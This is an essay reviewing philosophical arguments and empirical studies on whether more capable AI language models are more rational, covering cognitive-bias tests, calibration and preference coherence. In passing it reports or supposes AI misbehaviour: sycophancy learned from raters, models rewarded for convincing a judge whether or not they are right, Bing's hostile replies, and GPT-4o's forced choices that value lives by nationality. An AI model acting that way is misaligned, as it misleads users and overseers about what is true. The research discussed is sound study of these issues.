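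Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the example of image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. Researchers can make a classifier mislabel a picture by altering it in a way that nobody can see. Experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't detect. Critics had earlier taken the errors as proof that classifiers don't understand anything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such errors to optical illusions, which nobody regards as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

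If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, tests of human rationality could lead us to overestimate or underestimate machines. The bat-and-ball problem, for example, has a wrong answer that tempts people. A machine that solves it may still make mistakes that no psychologist has thought to test for, because no person would make them, while one that fails may reason well almost everywhere else. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also expect humans to keep some advantages for as long as the two differ in design. This is less convincing, since a machine's abilities could be uneven and still all be above the human level.

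Their view also undermines Vervaeke's 2024 argument that language models lacked general intelligence because a model could score in the top tenth on a law exam and yet not write a good eleventh-grade philosophy essay. The claim about essays is out of date, but the reasoning was faulty anyway. The general factor g is a pattern in how scores vary across many people, so a single machine's uneven scores can't show whether machines have anything similar. Researchers would have to compare many models to find out. By 2025, according to the summary of his lecture *What AI Can Never Be*, Vervaeke accepted that language models show forms of generalized intelligence and argued instead that they lack embodiment and caring.

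Some people do well on IQ tests and badly on the Linda problem, so intelligence doesn't guarantee rationality in every possible mind. We can learn how often machines have one without the other only by studying machines.

### Human causes of error in a trained model

The causal argument depends on why intelligent people reason badly and whether the same causes operate in an AI model, not on the correlation.

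People often settle for the easy answer because thinking takes effort. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each word or word fragment it produces, so it can't reduce the effort at each step, but it can stop reasoning too early. Developers have some reason to encourage this, because every extra step costs money. Stopping early resembles the human habit fairly closely but is easier to correct, because people have to remind themselves to work through every possibility, whereas a developer can attach that instruction to every question a model receives. Longer reasoning still helps only if the model at some point re-examines its first answer instead of just elaborating on it.

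Missing mindware seems a smaller problem for machines. A person can finish school without hearing of control groups, but a model trained on a large part of the written record has processed many descriptions of them. The model could still fail to apply the idea when a question doesn't mention control groups, and it may lack skills that people seldom write down.

Contaminated mindware, meaning acquired beliefs that make thinking worse, has a direct counterpart in language models. The text they learn from includes horoscopes, conspiracy theories and bad arguments, as well as emotional writing. *We Shouldn't Expect AI to Ever be Fully Rational*, a LessWrong forum post from the time of GPT-4, recalls that Microsoft's Bing chatbot replied angrily to a user and declared its love to a reporter. The post explains that a model trained to imitate human writing will pick up emotional habits along with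 knowledge. But contamination works differently in a model. Someone who believes in astrology probably believes in it most of the time, whereas a model has learned to continue both horoscopes and attacks on them, and the context affects which it produces.

Motivated belief is harder to transfer from people to machines. People defend opinions that comfort them or that tie them to their friends. If Vervaeke is right that machines care about nothing, they lack this important source of human bias. He treats indifference only as a defect, but it would also leave a machine with no reason for wishful thinking. Training can still produce a similar bias. If the people who rate a model's answers prefer to hear that they are right, the model will learn to agree with them, and its errors will follow the user's wishes.

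### Filtering for relevance

Vervaeke explains human irrationality through the way people filter information. His example, in *Meaning at Risk in the Age of Automated Information Processing*, is the sentence "Today will be windy". Countless things follow from it, and which of them matter depends on whether someone plans to go sailing, fly a kite or stay in and watch films. Checking every implication for relevance would take forever, but people somehow home in on a few and never consider the others. Vervaeke calls this relevance realization. Any such filter will sometimes discard something needed, and Vervaeke argues that we can't remove this bias without destroying our ability to adapt, so we can only try to keep it in check.

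Something like this certainly happens in AI systems. *Realize What Matters* (Theologitis, Light and colleagues, 2026) uses Vervaeke's theory to design R3Con, a system that answers questions about document collections too large for a language model to read at once. One test question asks whom Dracula killed on the voyage to England and during his stay there. Bram Stoker's novel consists of letters, diaries and newspaper cuttings, and none of them alone has the answer. A newspaper reports an unidentified corpse lashed to a ship's helm, which seems unimportant until one reads in the captain's log that he means to tie his hands to the wheel. One rival system dropped the crew's deaths from its notes before it reached the passages that show Dracula was aboard. Vervaeke has this kind of error in mind, where a filter discards something that turns out to matter.

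To reduce such errors, R3Con summarises what each document contributes to the task, then rereads each one alongside the summaries of the others. It leaves out the document's own summary so that any mistakes in it don't affect the second reading. It then organises the information to suit the question, for example in a table of deaths and their causes, and works out the answer from that. R3Con found all 13 victims, which none of the nine rival systems did. On two sets of test questions about real documents, it beat the best rival by about 20 and 8 percentage points.

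So a machine can make errors of relevance, and a better procedure can correct many of them without the machine caring about the truth, which counts against the claim that only a caring agent can correct them. The procedure's success doesn't prove Vervaeke's theory, since rereading documents in light of one another makes sense on any theory.

Vervaeke could reply that R3Con never faced the real problem, because someone gave it the question and the documents. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024), which Vervaeke co-wrote, defends this view. It argues that an algorithm works in a "small world", where the rules have already defined every problem, while an organism lives in a large world and has to turn a vague situation into a definite problem before it can solve anything. Relevance depends on one's goals, and the paper holds that only living things, which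 must keep themselves alive, have goals of their own. It concludes that algorithms don't solve the problem of relevance because they never encounter it.

This is a problem for Vervaeke's argument about AI. If filtering for relevance is what makes people deceive themselves, and machines don't do it, then machines lack the main cause of human self-deception. Vervaeke could reply that language models "piggyback" on human relevance realization, as he says in the 2024 conversation. People have already decided what was worth noticing and writing down, so a model trained on their writing could inherit their blind spots. That is plausible, but the argument would then be about flaws in training data, which developers can address without creating artificial life.

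Vervaeke thinks that artificial life would be necessary. On the podcast Into the Impossible, he contrasts a fire with a paramecium, a single-celled organism that moves towards food and away from poison. The paramecium needs information to survive, so information matters to it. In his view, only a system that maintains itself in this way could care about what is true.

Everything we know of that cares about truth is alive, but it is hard to know how much weight to give this. All the examples share one ancestry, so we can't distinguish what caring about truth requires from what living things happen to have in common. Inferences about machines from a correlation among people have the same problem. Staying alive also doesn't ensure a concern for truth, since a paramecium has none and a comforting falsehood can sometimes help a person get by.

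A spellchecker can correct errors without caring about them. But correction requires a standard to check against, and a spellchecker's standard comes from outside. Vervaeke's point is more persuasive for questions where no outside standard exists, or where nobody is checking. An indifferent system might then stop at an answer that merely looks good. People who care about the truth also make that mistake, though, and whether caring is the only remedy is an open question.

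### What "intelligence" means for a machine

On some definitions, a highly intelligent but irrational machine is close to a contradiction. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 to measure the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ that yield a limited total reward. V(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect to collect in an environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.

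An agent that misreads evidence or works against its own interests collects less reward and gets a lower score. Instrumental rationality is therefore part of what the formula measures, so it makes little sense to ask how strongly it correlates with the score. An agent could still score high while doing very badly in any one complicated environment, because each has a tiny weight.

When discussing the goals of AI systems, the philosopher Nick Bostrom also uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define it as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. They don't think a single number can capture it, because there are endless goals and environments and no neutral way to weight them. Legg and Hutter's formula, for example, weights each environment by the length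 of the shortest program that describes it, which depends on the programming language.

Benchmark scores, which developers usually cite as evidence of capability, measure something narrower. A typical benchmark is a set of clearly stated problems with known answers, and the model is told what to do. This is like an IQ test, and a gap between capability and rationality could arise for the same reason as in people, because the test doesn't measure what the system does when nobody has pointed out a problem. Benchmarks in which a model has to plan and carry out a long project are closer to Legg and Hutter's idea.

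The argument from people to machines often switches between the narrow and broad meanings of intelligence. In the narrow sense, a system could be intelligent because it does well on tests, yet be bad at reaching goals. It would then be less powerful than we would expect from its scores, though it could still do damage. The broad sense already includes much of instrumental rationality, because it means being good at reaching goals.

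People also disagree about whether an intelligent system needs goals. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* discusses an argument that a language model could be intelligent in the way the Oracle of Delphi was supposed to be, by giving accurate answers, and only when asked. Such a system could have false or inconsistent beliefs, but it could hardly be judged on how well it pursues its goals, because it would have none of its own.

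### Does training make a model rational?

The LessWrong post argues that language models will always be somewhat irrational because of how developers train them. In the main stage of training, a model learns to predict text. When it learns chess from records of games, it gets the same reward whether the player it is imitating wins or loses. Nothing in this process directly favours true beliefs or successful plans, so when a model reasons well, it is imitating good reasoning. The post calls this rationality "incidental" and brittle, because the model might at any moment start imitating something else. The danger it describes comes mainly from very capable systems, such as an AI that skilfully breaks into the Pentagon's computers for no good reason.

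Several readers objected in the comments. One pointed out that much of the text a model learns from gives results without showing how they were reached. To predict those results, the model has to find some way of getting them, which may not involve copying anyone's reasoning. *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2025) likewise argues that calling language models "just next-token predictors" doesn't by itself show that they lack genuine cognition. Knowing how a model was trained doesn't settle what it learned in order to predict well.

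Another objection is that developers no longer train models only on prediction, but also reward them for results, such as a program that runs or a valid proof. This matters for biases such as probability matching. A model that has learned to imitate people will, like many of them, spread its bets across both sides of a biased coin, but rewarding it for each win will tend to teach it to bet on the more likely side every time, even if nobody in its training data did so.

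The best reason to expect capability and rationality to rise together in machines is that irrational choices lead to worse results, and training on results removes such choices. One commenter on the post made a similar point, saying that capability lies in the direction of rationality. Even Vervaeke predicts that companies will lose millions of dollars to the errors of irrational machines, and that this will give them a strong incentive to build in self-correction.

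But training on results can only remove errors that lower the reward during training. A bias that matters once in a million cases will probably survive. So will a bias on questions nobody can score, such as what would have happened under a different policy. If the scoring is faulty, training can make things worse, because a model rewarded for convincing a judge will learn to be convincing whether or not it is right.

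According to a more theoretical argument, a sufficiently advanced system would remove its own inconsistencies. Suppose that an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay £1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. Starting with A, it pays to get C, then B, then A again. It is now £3 poorer and has what it started with, and a trader can repeat the cycle until the agent runs out of money. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system able to improve itself would try to remove such weaknesses, because they waste resources it could use for its goals. It would therefore come to behave more like an agent that maximises expected utility.

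Some people argue that the distinction between intelligence and rationality fits humans but not self-improving machines. A person's basic mental capacity is more or less fixed, but they have to learn to use it well, so the two can differ a lot. A machine that can redesign itself could work on both and use gains in one to improve the other. This may be right for faults the machine can detect, but it has to judge its own design with the reasoning it already has, and a flaw in that reasoning may also hide the flaw. Intelligent people can study their own biases too, but the bias blind spot suggests that many of them look mainly at other people's.

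Critics have also questioned how much coherence arguments prove. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in 2018 that any behaviour maximises some utility function if we describe outcomes in enough detail. The agent that goes round in circles might enjoy trading. To call it irrational, we need to assume something about what it wants, such as keeping its money. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has argued that an agent needn't maximise expected utility to avoid sure losses. For some pairs of options, it may neither prefer one nor be indifferent between them, and it can still avoid sure losses by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

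An inconsistency does little harm if nobody exploits it, so there may be little pressure to remove it. Coherence also requires only that an agent's preferences and beliefs fit together, so the beliefs can still be false. For example, an astrologer whose probabilities obey all the axioms can avoid every guaranteed loss while holding false beliefs about the influence of the planets. Omohundro's argument therefore gives some reason to expect advanced systems to be consistent where inconsistency would harm them, but a weaker reason to expect their beliefs to fit the evidence.

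### Rationality and goals

None of this shows what goals an intelligent machine would have. On that question, Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. His well-known illustration is an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Nothing about this AI is instrumentally irrational. Its beliefs may be accurate and its plans excellent, and it is dangerous because it is so good at pursuing a terrible goal.

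The gap between intelligence and rationality raises a different worry, that a machine may have false beliefs or act against its own goals. A machine with good goals could do harm this way, while a perfectly rational one could still have terrible goals. The LessWrong post also raises the possibility that an AI "might not want anything at all" and just do things. Such a system would have no stable goal for the orthogonality thesis to describe.

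Vervaeke only partly agrees with the thesis. He accepts that a machine can be very intelligent and indifferent to everything people value. But he counts caring about the truth as part of rationality, and he doubts that a system could become much more rational without also becoming more caring and humble. As evidence, he cites Socrates, Jesus and the Buddha as people who combined great insight with deep concern for others. He therefore suggests that developers try to orient machines towards what is true, good and beautiful instead of aligning them with human wishes.

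These are only a few examples, and people tend to remember someone as a sage partly because they were kind. The sages were also all human, so they can't show that insight and kindness would go together in a mind of another design. Nothing in the usual definitions of epistemic and instrumental rationality connects insight and kindness. A machine could care a great deal about accurate beliefs and use them only to make paperclips.

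## Do AI models show human biases, and does capability remove them?

Language models make some of the same errors as people. The more capable ones have almost stopped making the textbook errors, but an irrelevant detail in a question can still change their answers, and on some tests it shifts their answers in the opposite direction from people's. The evidence goes out of date quickly because new models come out every few months. It is also hard to interpret, because psychologists designed most of the tests for people, who usually haven't seen the answers, whereas models may have seen them in training.

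### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave 12 classic problems to GPT-3, which predates ChatGPT. It got six right, and its six mistakes were all ones that people commonly make. It committed the conjunction fallacy on the Linda problem and gave the tempting wrong answer to all three CRT problems. But it solved Wason's card task, which most people get wrong.

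Binz and Schulz suspected that GPT-3's training data included these problems, and its answers to slightly altered versions supported this. When they listed the four cards in a different order, GPT-3 no longer chose the right ones. In the taxi problem, where every cab is green or blue, it gave a 20 percent probability that the cab in the accident was black, an answer that no known human bias explains.

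In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) gave 150 newly written Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) problems to OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-4. They also gave a few of the problems to each of about 450 people.

| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (the latest version tested) | 5% | 80% |
| People | 38% | 55% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
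| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 96% | 0% |

The smallest models gave the tempting answer less than 5 percent of the time, because they mostly failed to understand the question. So as models improved, this human-like error became more common and then disappeared. Someone who compared only the weaker models would have concluded that capability makes models more biased.

Part of the improvement came from writing out the working, which the ChatGPT models usually did. But GPT-4 still got 88 percent right when told to give the shortest possible answer. It may have learned the pattern from similar problems in its training data. Hagendorff and colleagues showed how easily this can happen by giving GPT-3 solved examples before each question. On problems like the bat and ball, its accuracy rose from 0 to about 78 percent after 30 examples. The answer to all of them is

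(total price − price difference) / 2,

so changing the objects and the prices doesn't make a new problem.

Training data contamination explains less of the results on trick questions such as "Where on their bodies do whales have their gills?", because these questions don't follow a common formula. GPT-4 spotted the false assumption 88 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for people.

### Familiar problems in disguise

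A stricter test for contamination keeps a problem's mathematical structure but changes the story around it. *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) applies this test to models from eight companies, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1. Each model answered both with reasoning, where it writes out intermediate steps first, and without it. The average score was 0.96 on 50 standard probability exercises but 0.59 on 20 counterintuitive ones, most of which needed only elementary methods. GPT-5.4 with reasoning had the highest score on the counterintuitive exercises, 0.84.

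The models were nearly perfect on well-known paradoxes in their usual wording, but disguising the paradoxes lowered performance by over 20 percent on average. One of the paradoxes was the Monty Hall problem. A contestant hoping to win a car picks one of three doors. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a sheep. The contestant does better to switch to the remaining door.

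In the altered version, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a sheep for which a billionaire will pay a fortune. The contestant wants the valuable sheep. The host, who can't tell the sheep apart, opens one of the other doors that hides a sheep, and it turns out to be the ordinary one. If the contestant had picked the valuable sheep, the host was certain to reveal the ordinary one. If the contestant had picked the car, the host had an even chance of revealing either. The contestant can't have picked the ordinary sheep, since the host has just revealed it. So

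P(first door hides the valuable sheep) = (1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 2/3,

and the contestant should stay. Several models said to switch, which is the right answer to the famous problem and the wrong answer to this one.

The average decline could understate how much models rely on familiar wording, because some of the stronger ones recognised the original problem anyway. But an odd story may make a problem harder for anyone, and Avena and colleagues did not test people on the same problems. People might well have scored below 0.59 on the counterintuitive set. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites a study that directly compared GPT-5 with people on the conjunction fallacy. GPT-5 broke the rule in 18.8 percent of its judgements, and people did in 58.5 percent of theirs.

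### Paired prompts

Newer tests mostly avoid problems whose answers are well known. They present the same decision in two versions, changing one feature that shouldn't matter, and measure how much the answer changes. For *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues built 30,000 such tests covering 30 biases in 200 management scenarios.

In one test of anchoring, the model plays a marketing manager at a telecommunications company who has to set aside a budget for promoting a new service on social media. In the control version, it simply picks a level from 11 options, running from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. The other version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87 percent. If the model picks 40 percent in the first version and 60 percent in the second, the anchor has moved it by two options. A simple score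 divides the shift by the largest one possible:

score = (7 − 5) / (11 − 1) = 0.20,

where 7 and 5 are the positions of the chosen options on the list. A positive score means that the answer moved as it would in people, a negative score means that it moved the other way, and zero means that the number made no difference. Malberg and colleagues use a somewhat different formula, which divides by the larger answer's distance from a reference point instead of by the length of the scale, so their scores aren't directly comparable with this one.

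Unlike a person, a model keeps no memory between separate sessions, so researchers can give it both versions as often as they like without one affecting its answer to the other.

But the test detects inconsistency rather than error, because nobody knows what the budget should be. It also depends on the added detail being irrelevant, which is debatable for anchoring. A manager asked about 87 percent might reasonably suspect that somebody thinks a large budget is needed. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* addresses this by presenting the same number sometimes as the output of a random generator, which makes it clearly irrelevant, and sometimes as coming from a reliable source.

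Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models, all from 2024 or earlier, for 30 biases and found each bias in at least some of the models. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models for eight biases, using 2.8 million responses, and found behaviour consistent with a bias in 17.8 to 57.3 percent of cases. So irrelevant influences clearly affected the models, though far from always.

### Does longer reasoning reduce bias?

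If models think the way dual-process theory says people do, more deliberate reasoning should weaken their biases. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested this with 30 scenarios from Malberg and colleagues' collection, five for each of six biases. The seven models were Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without reasoning, GPT-5.1, and a reasoning and a non-reasoning model each from DeepSeek and Qwen. Kraishan set different limits on how long the models could reason and repeated each prompt ten times, for a total of 12,350 calls.

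Reasoning didn't reduce the shifts. Their average size, regardless of direction, was 0.031 larger with reasoning than without it (95 percent interval −0.010 to 0.074). That increase could be due to chance, but the typical shift without reasoning was about 0.25, and the interval makes even a 10 percent reduction from that unlikely. Within each model, the shifts also did not reliably shrink as the reasoning got longer.

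The direction of the shifts was more surprising. The table gives the average for each bias.

| Bias | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.16 | +0.11 to +0.22 |
| Availability (judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind) | −0.04 | −0.07 to +0.01 |
| Escalation of commitment (sticking to a failing plan because of past investment) | −0.07 | −0.12 to −0.03 |
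| Confirmation bias | −0.14 | −0.25 to −0.04 |
| Framing | −0.34 | −0.40 to −0.25 |
| Loss aversion (giving losses more weight than equal gains) | −0.59 | −0.91 to +0.03 |

Anchoring was the only bias that ran in the human direction. Four of the others ran the opposite way in all seven models, but with only five scenarios per bias, the reversal was statistically reliable only for framing. Kraishan suggests that training models to give answers people approve of may have made them overcorrect. A model that overcorrects for framing is as inconsistent as one that shows the human bias, but a test designed to detect only the human error would miss it.

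The result for loss aversion is harder to interpret. Kraishan says the two versions of each scenario contain the same relevant information, but also that an agent who maximised expected value would produce the reversal. These claims can't both be true, because such an agent would give the same answer to equivalent questions. If the second claim is right, a large negative score on these items may reflect a sensible choice.

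The study also provides little evidence about long reasoning. Claude Haiku averaged only about 400 to 600 tokens (words or word fragments), even when allowed 8,192, and GPT-5.1 used fewer than 120. The DeepSeek and Qwen models used more, roughly 1,300 to 1,600, but did not follow the limits. Claude Haiku is also the small model in its family, and all seven models were well behind the best ones by the time the study came out.

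Adding one line to the prompt that told the model to restate every number before answering reduced anchoring on all five items that tested for it. Kraishan contrasts this with the failure of reasoning, but the reduction was only 0.015, which is less than a tenth of the anchoring effect and not quite statistically significant.

Other studies of anchoring disagree. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) found no anchoring in GPT-3, but later models clearly show it. According to *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, two 2025 studies, one of them on price negotiations, found less anchoring in reasoning models. A 2026 study found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models, even when the prompt included an instruction to ignore the anchor. The studies used different tasks and models, so capability may reduce anchoring in some settings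 without removing it in general.

### Rationality scores for machines

*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines dozens of tests from six domains: psychology, cognitive science, decision-making, economics, game theory and collective rationality. It covers 20 models from 2022 to 2024, up to GPT-4o, and the larger models generally scored higher. Size may not be the cause, because the larger models also tended to be commercial ones with better training. The makers of those models also mostly don't publish their sizes.

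Reasoning models had a less consistent advantage. In the cognitive science domain, where people scored 0.58, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored higher than GPT-4o (0.77 versus 0.68), but DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored slightly lower than its ordinary model V3 (0.75 versus 0.79).

Zhou and colleagues changed the names and numbers in three popular tests to check for contamination, and most models scored about the same as before. This shows that these models hadn't just memorised the exact wording. But changing names and numbers keeps the familiar pattern of each problem, and Avena and colleagues found large declines in scores only after changing the whole story.

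The total score also combines tests that have correct answers, such as the CRT, on which o1 and GPT-4o got perfect scores, with questionnaires on which the model describes itself. The psychology domain consists entirely of these questionnaires, with scales for self-reflection, managing emotions and enjoying effortful thought. In the economics domain, a model scores higher by reporting less willingness to take risks, even though expected utility theory allows any attitude to risk.

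The prompts told the model to "act like a participant in this survey", so a model might give a typical human answer because the prompt seems to call for one. Models can do this. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) asked models to predict the choices of 1,648 people, and the predictions reproduced the people's framing and status quo biases. GPT-4 models matched the human pattern better than GPT-5 did. Reproducing a bias on request doesn't mean a model's own decisions are biased.

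### Can a model fill in a questionnaire?

In *Rationality Check!*, all the models rated themselves as more rational decision-makers than people rate themselves, but most, especially the newer ones, also rated themselves as more avoidant, dependent and spontaneous. These ratings don't fit together well, but one would expect them from a respondent who tends to agree with any statement on a questionnaire.

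Psychologists detect this habit by including statements that point in opposite directions, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while someone who agrees with everything accepts both. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, applied this to 56 models and to data from 20,993 people. They averaged each respondent's answers to the two kinds of statement and correlated the two averages. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, the correlation is negative, and if they differ mainly in how readily they agree, it is positive. The share of the variance due to this response bias is

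share = (1 + r) / 2.

Across five personality traits, response bias accounts for 9 to 16 percent of the variance between people and 81 to 90 percent of the variance between models. For neuroticism, r was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models, which gives shares of 9 percent and 84 percent.

The bias was also larger in models than in people in absolute terms. Its high share alone doesn't show this, because the share would also be high if models barely differed in the trait. Over a wider set of personality and risk tests, the bias averaged 0.48 in open models and 0.23 in ten proprietary ones, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, compared with 0.09 for the average person. More capable models therefore answer more consistently, but even these were much less consistent than the average person.

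Although these weren't tests of rationality, one of the risk questionnaires also appears in *Rationality Check!*, so a rise in that benchmark's total could partly reflect a change in how models use a rating scale. The tests with correct answers are a better guide to whether larger models reason better, but even there, a model choosing between gambles, for example, may favour whichever option carries a certain label. Researchers can guard against this by swapping the labels, so that a model with a real preference for one gamble would choose the opposite letter.

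### Testing a guess

For models that act on their own, it is useful to test how they look for evidence. In a 1960 experiment, Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule, and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. The rule was just that the numbers increase. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12 gets a yes and learns little. Trying 1, 2, 3, which doesn't fit the guess, also gets a yes, and this shows that the guess is wrong.

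In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models, from GPT-4o to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a version of this task with many rules and up to 45 turns. They counted how often each model proposed triples that didn't fit its current guess at the rule. Models that proposed more of these triples found the rule more often, and larger models generally did better than smaller ones in the same family. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, finding the rule in 73 percent of games.

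Three Qwen models found the rule more often with reasoning on than with it off, but they also became more prone to confirm their guesses. The largest model's success rate rose from 33 to 41 percent of games. For every 100 tests that fitted its guess, the number that contradicted it fell from 50 to 14. A higher success rate therefore doesn't show that a model has lost this bias.

Testing cases that fit a guess can expose a mistake when the true rule is narrower than the guess. If the guess is "any increasing numbers" and the true rule is "increasing even numbers", then 1, 2, 3 fits the guess but gets a no. Jhaveri and colleagues mostly used broad rules, for which testing cases that don't fit the guess is the better strategy. A model that does badly in their game might do better where the truth is narrower than its first guess.

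### Reducing the bias

Together, two instructions that psychologists developed for people raised the reasoning models' average success rate on this task from 42 to 56 percent. One told the model to take a property of its last triple and try the opposite. The other asked it to find two rules at once, one for triples labelled "DAX" and one for all others, labelled "MED", so that neither answer counts as a failure. But the two-rule instruction lowered the success rate of three of the five models without reasoning.

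Jhaveri and colleagues also trained models to behave this way without the instructions. The trained models did better at a different puzzle (working out which objects switch on a machine) and at correcting their own mistakes in mathematics. This is more encouraging than most training studies in people, which usually test the same kinds of problem they taught.

Whether a warning helps depends on the bias. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5, all from 2024. On opinion questions, these models picked the first option 77 to 79 percent of the time, compared with about 37 percent expected by chance. Telling them that the order of the options doesn't indicate quality greatly reduced this bias. Similar warnings about judgement biases, a group that includes anchoring and sunk costs, made performance slightly worse.

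Huang and colleagues then tried to reduce bias in the two open models by altering their internal activity, a method called activation steering. They compared each model's activity on prompts that encouraged a mental shortcut with its activity on prompts that discouraged it. The difference gave them a direction, which they subtracted from the model's activity as it ran. This cut the share of biased answers by 26 to 32 percent. Llama's performance on other benchmarks barely changed, but steering Qwen away from judgement biases lowered its scores by up to 19 percentage points. The direction may also partly represent the advice in the prompts rather than the bias itself, because the prompts differed in that advice.

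## Do more capable AI models become more coherent and better calibrated?

The AI counterpart of the 0.3 figure would be a correlation, across many models, between capability and some aspect of rationality. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) developed a way to measure this in *Safetywashing*. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and found the single dimension along which the models differed most. They used each model's position on that dimension as its capability score, then correlated these scores with the models' results on tests of calibration, truthfulness and other properties.

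The dimension looks much like g. It accounted for 71 percent of the variation in benchmark scores, compared with about half for g on an IQ test. The benchmarks correlated 0.675 with one another on average, compared with about 0.30 for human mental tests. But the models ranged from very small to some of the largest open models of the time. If psychologists tested five-year-olds and adults together, their tests would also correlate strongly, because adults do better at almost everything.

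Correlations across models are hard to interpret for other reasons too. Models come in families that share training data and methods, so ten models from two developers give much less information than ten unrelated ones. Newer models also tend to differ from older ones in size, data, training and how long they reason, so if they are more coherent, any of these differences could be the reason.

### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

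The best-known study of whether models have coherent preferences is *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". Each pair appeared in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would be scored as indifferent.

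The researchers assumed that a model's utility for an outcome x varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). The probability that it chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the model should choose x about 76 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the means and standard deviations to some of each model's choices and used them to predict others. The predictions were more accurate for larger models.

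They also counted cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, tended to have fewer cycles, and the rate was below 1 percent for the largest models. More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

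One result points the other way. The more capable models discounted future money more hyperbolically, as people tend to do. A hyperbolic discounter values an amount A after a delay of D months at

A / (1 + kD).

If k is 0.1, $1,050 in a month is worth $955 today, so the discounter prefers $1,000 now. If both payments are delayed by another year, the smaller one is worth $455 and the larger one $457, so the discounter prefers to wait for the larger one, but will switch to the smaller one when the year is up. An exponential discounter never reverses like this. The models always chose between a delayed sum and $1,000 immediately, so the study doesn't show whether they would reverse their preferences.

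### Forced choices and real ones

Some of the preferences were disturbing. For example, the utilities fitted to GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that when the country comparisons were repeated with a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose that option every time. When it had to favour one side, a ranking of countries reappeared.

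Economists often force people to choose, reasoning that indifferent people will choose at random and look indifferent on average. GPT-4o's choices didn't average out this way, so it seems to favour some countries when it has to choose. Its neutral answers may also reflect training on how to answer sensitive questions. But an agent that would really trade ten lives in one country for one in another would not be indifferent between one life in each. GPT-4o's answers therefore depend on the response format, which is a kind of incoherence that counting cycles would not detect.

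*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models choose which of two Quora questions to answer, and then answer it. The models' scores on a capability index correlated at −0.67 with their rate of preference cycles, so more capable models tended to be more coherent. This is probably the closest machine counterpart to the human correlation of 0.3, and it is more than twice as large in magnitude.

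The correlation is also quite uncertain. If the 20 models were independent, the 95 percent interval would run from about −0.86 to −0.32. But they came from ten developers, and if they count as only ten independent observations, the interval widens to between −0.91 and −0.07. The size of the correlation also depends on the models' wide range of capability, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4. By the formula for restricted range, a group with half the spread in capability would give a correlation of about −0.41.

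Some weaker models also tended to pick whichever option came first, or second, which can create cycles. Without the most affected models, the correlation was −0.60. In a similar experiment with tasks from 44 occupations, it was only −0.25 after the same exclusion, and the interval for 13 models easily includes zero. Wang and colleagues prefer to keep all the models, because choices that depend on position are incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for measuring how consistently models behave, but the filtered figures are more informative about whether more capable models have better-ordered preferences.

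### One ordering or several?

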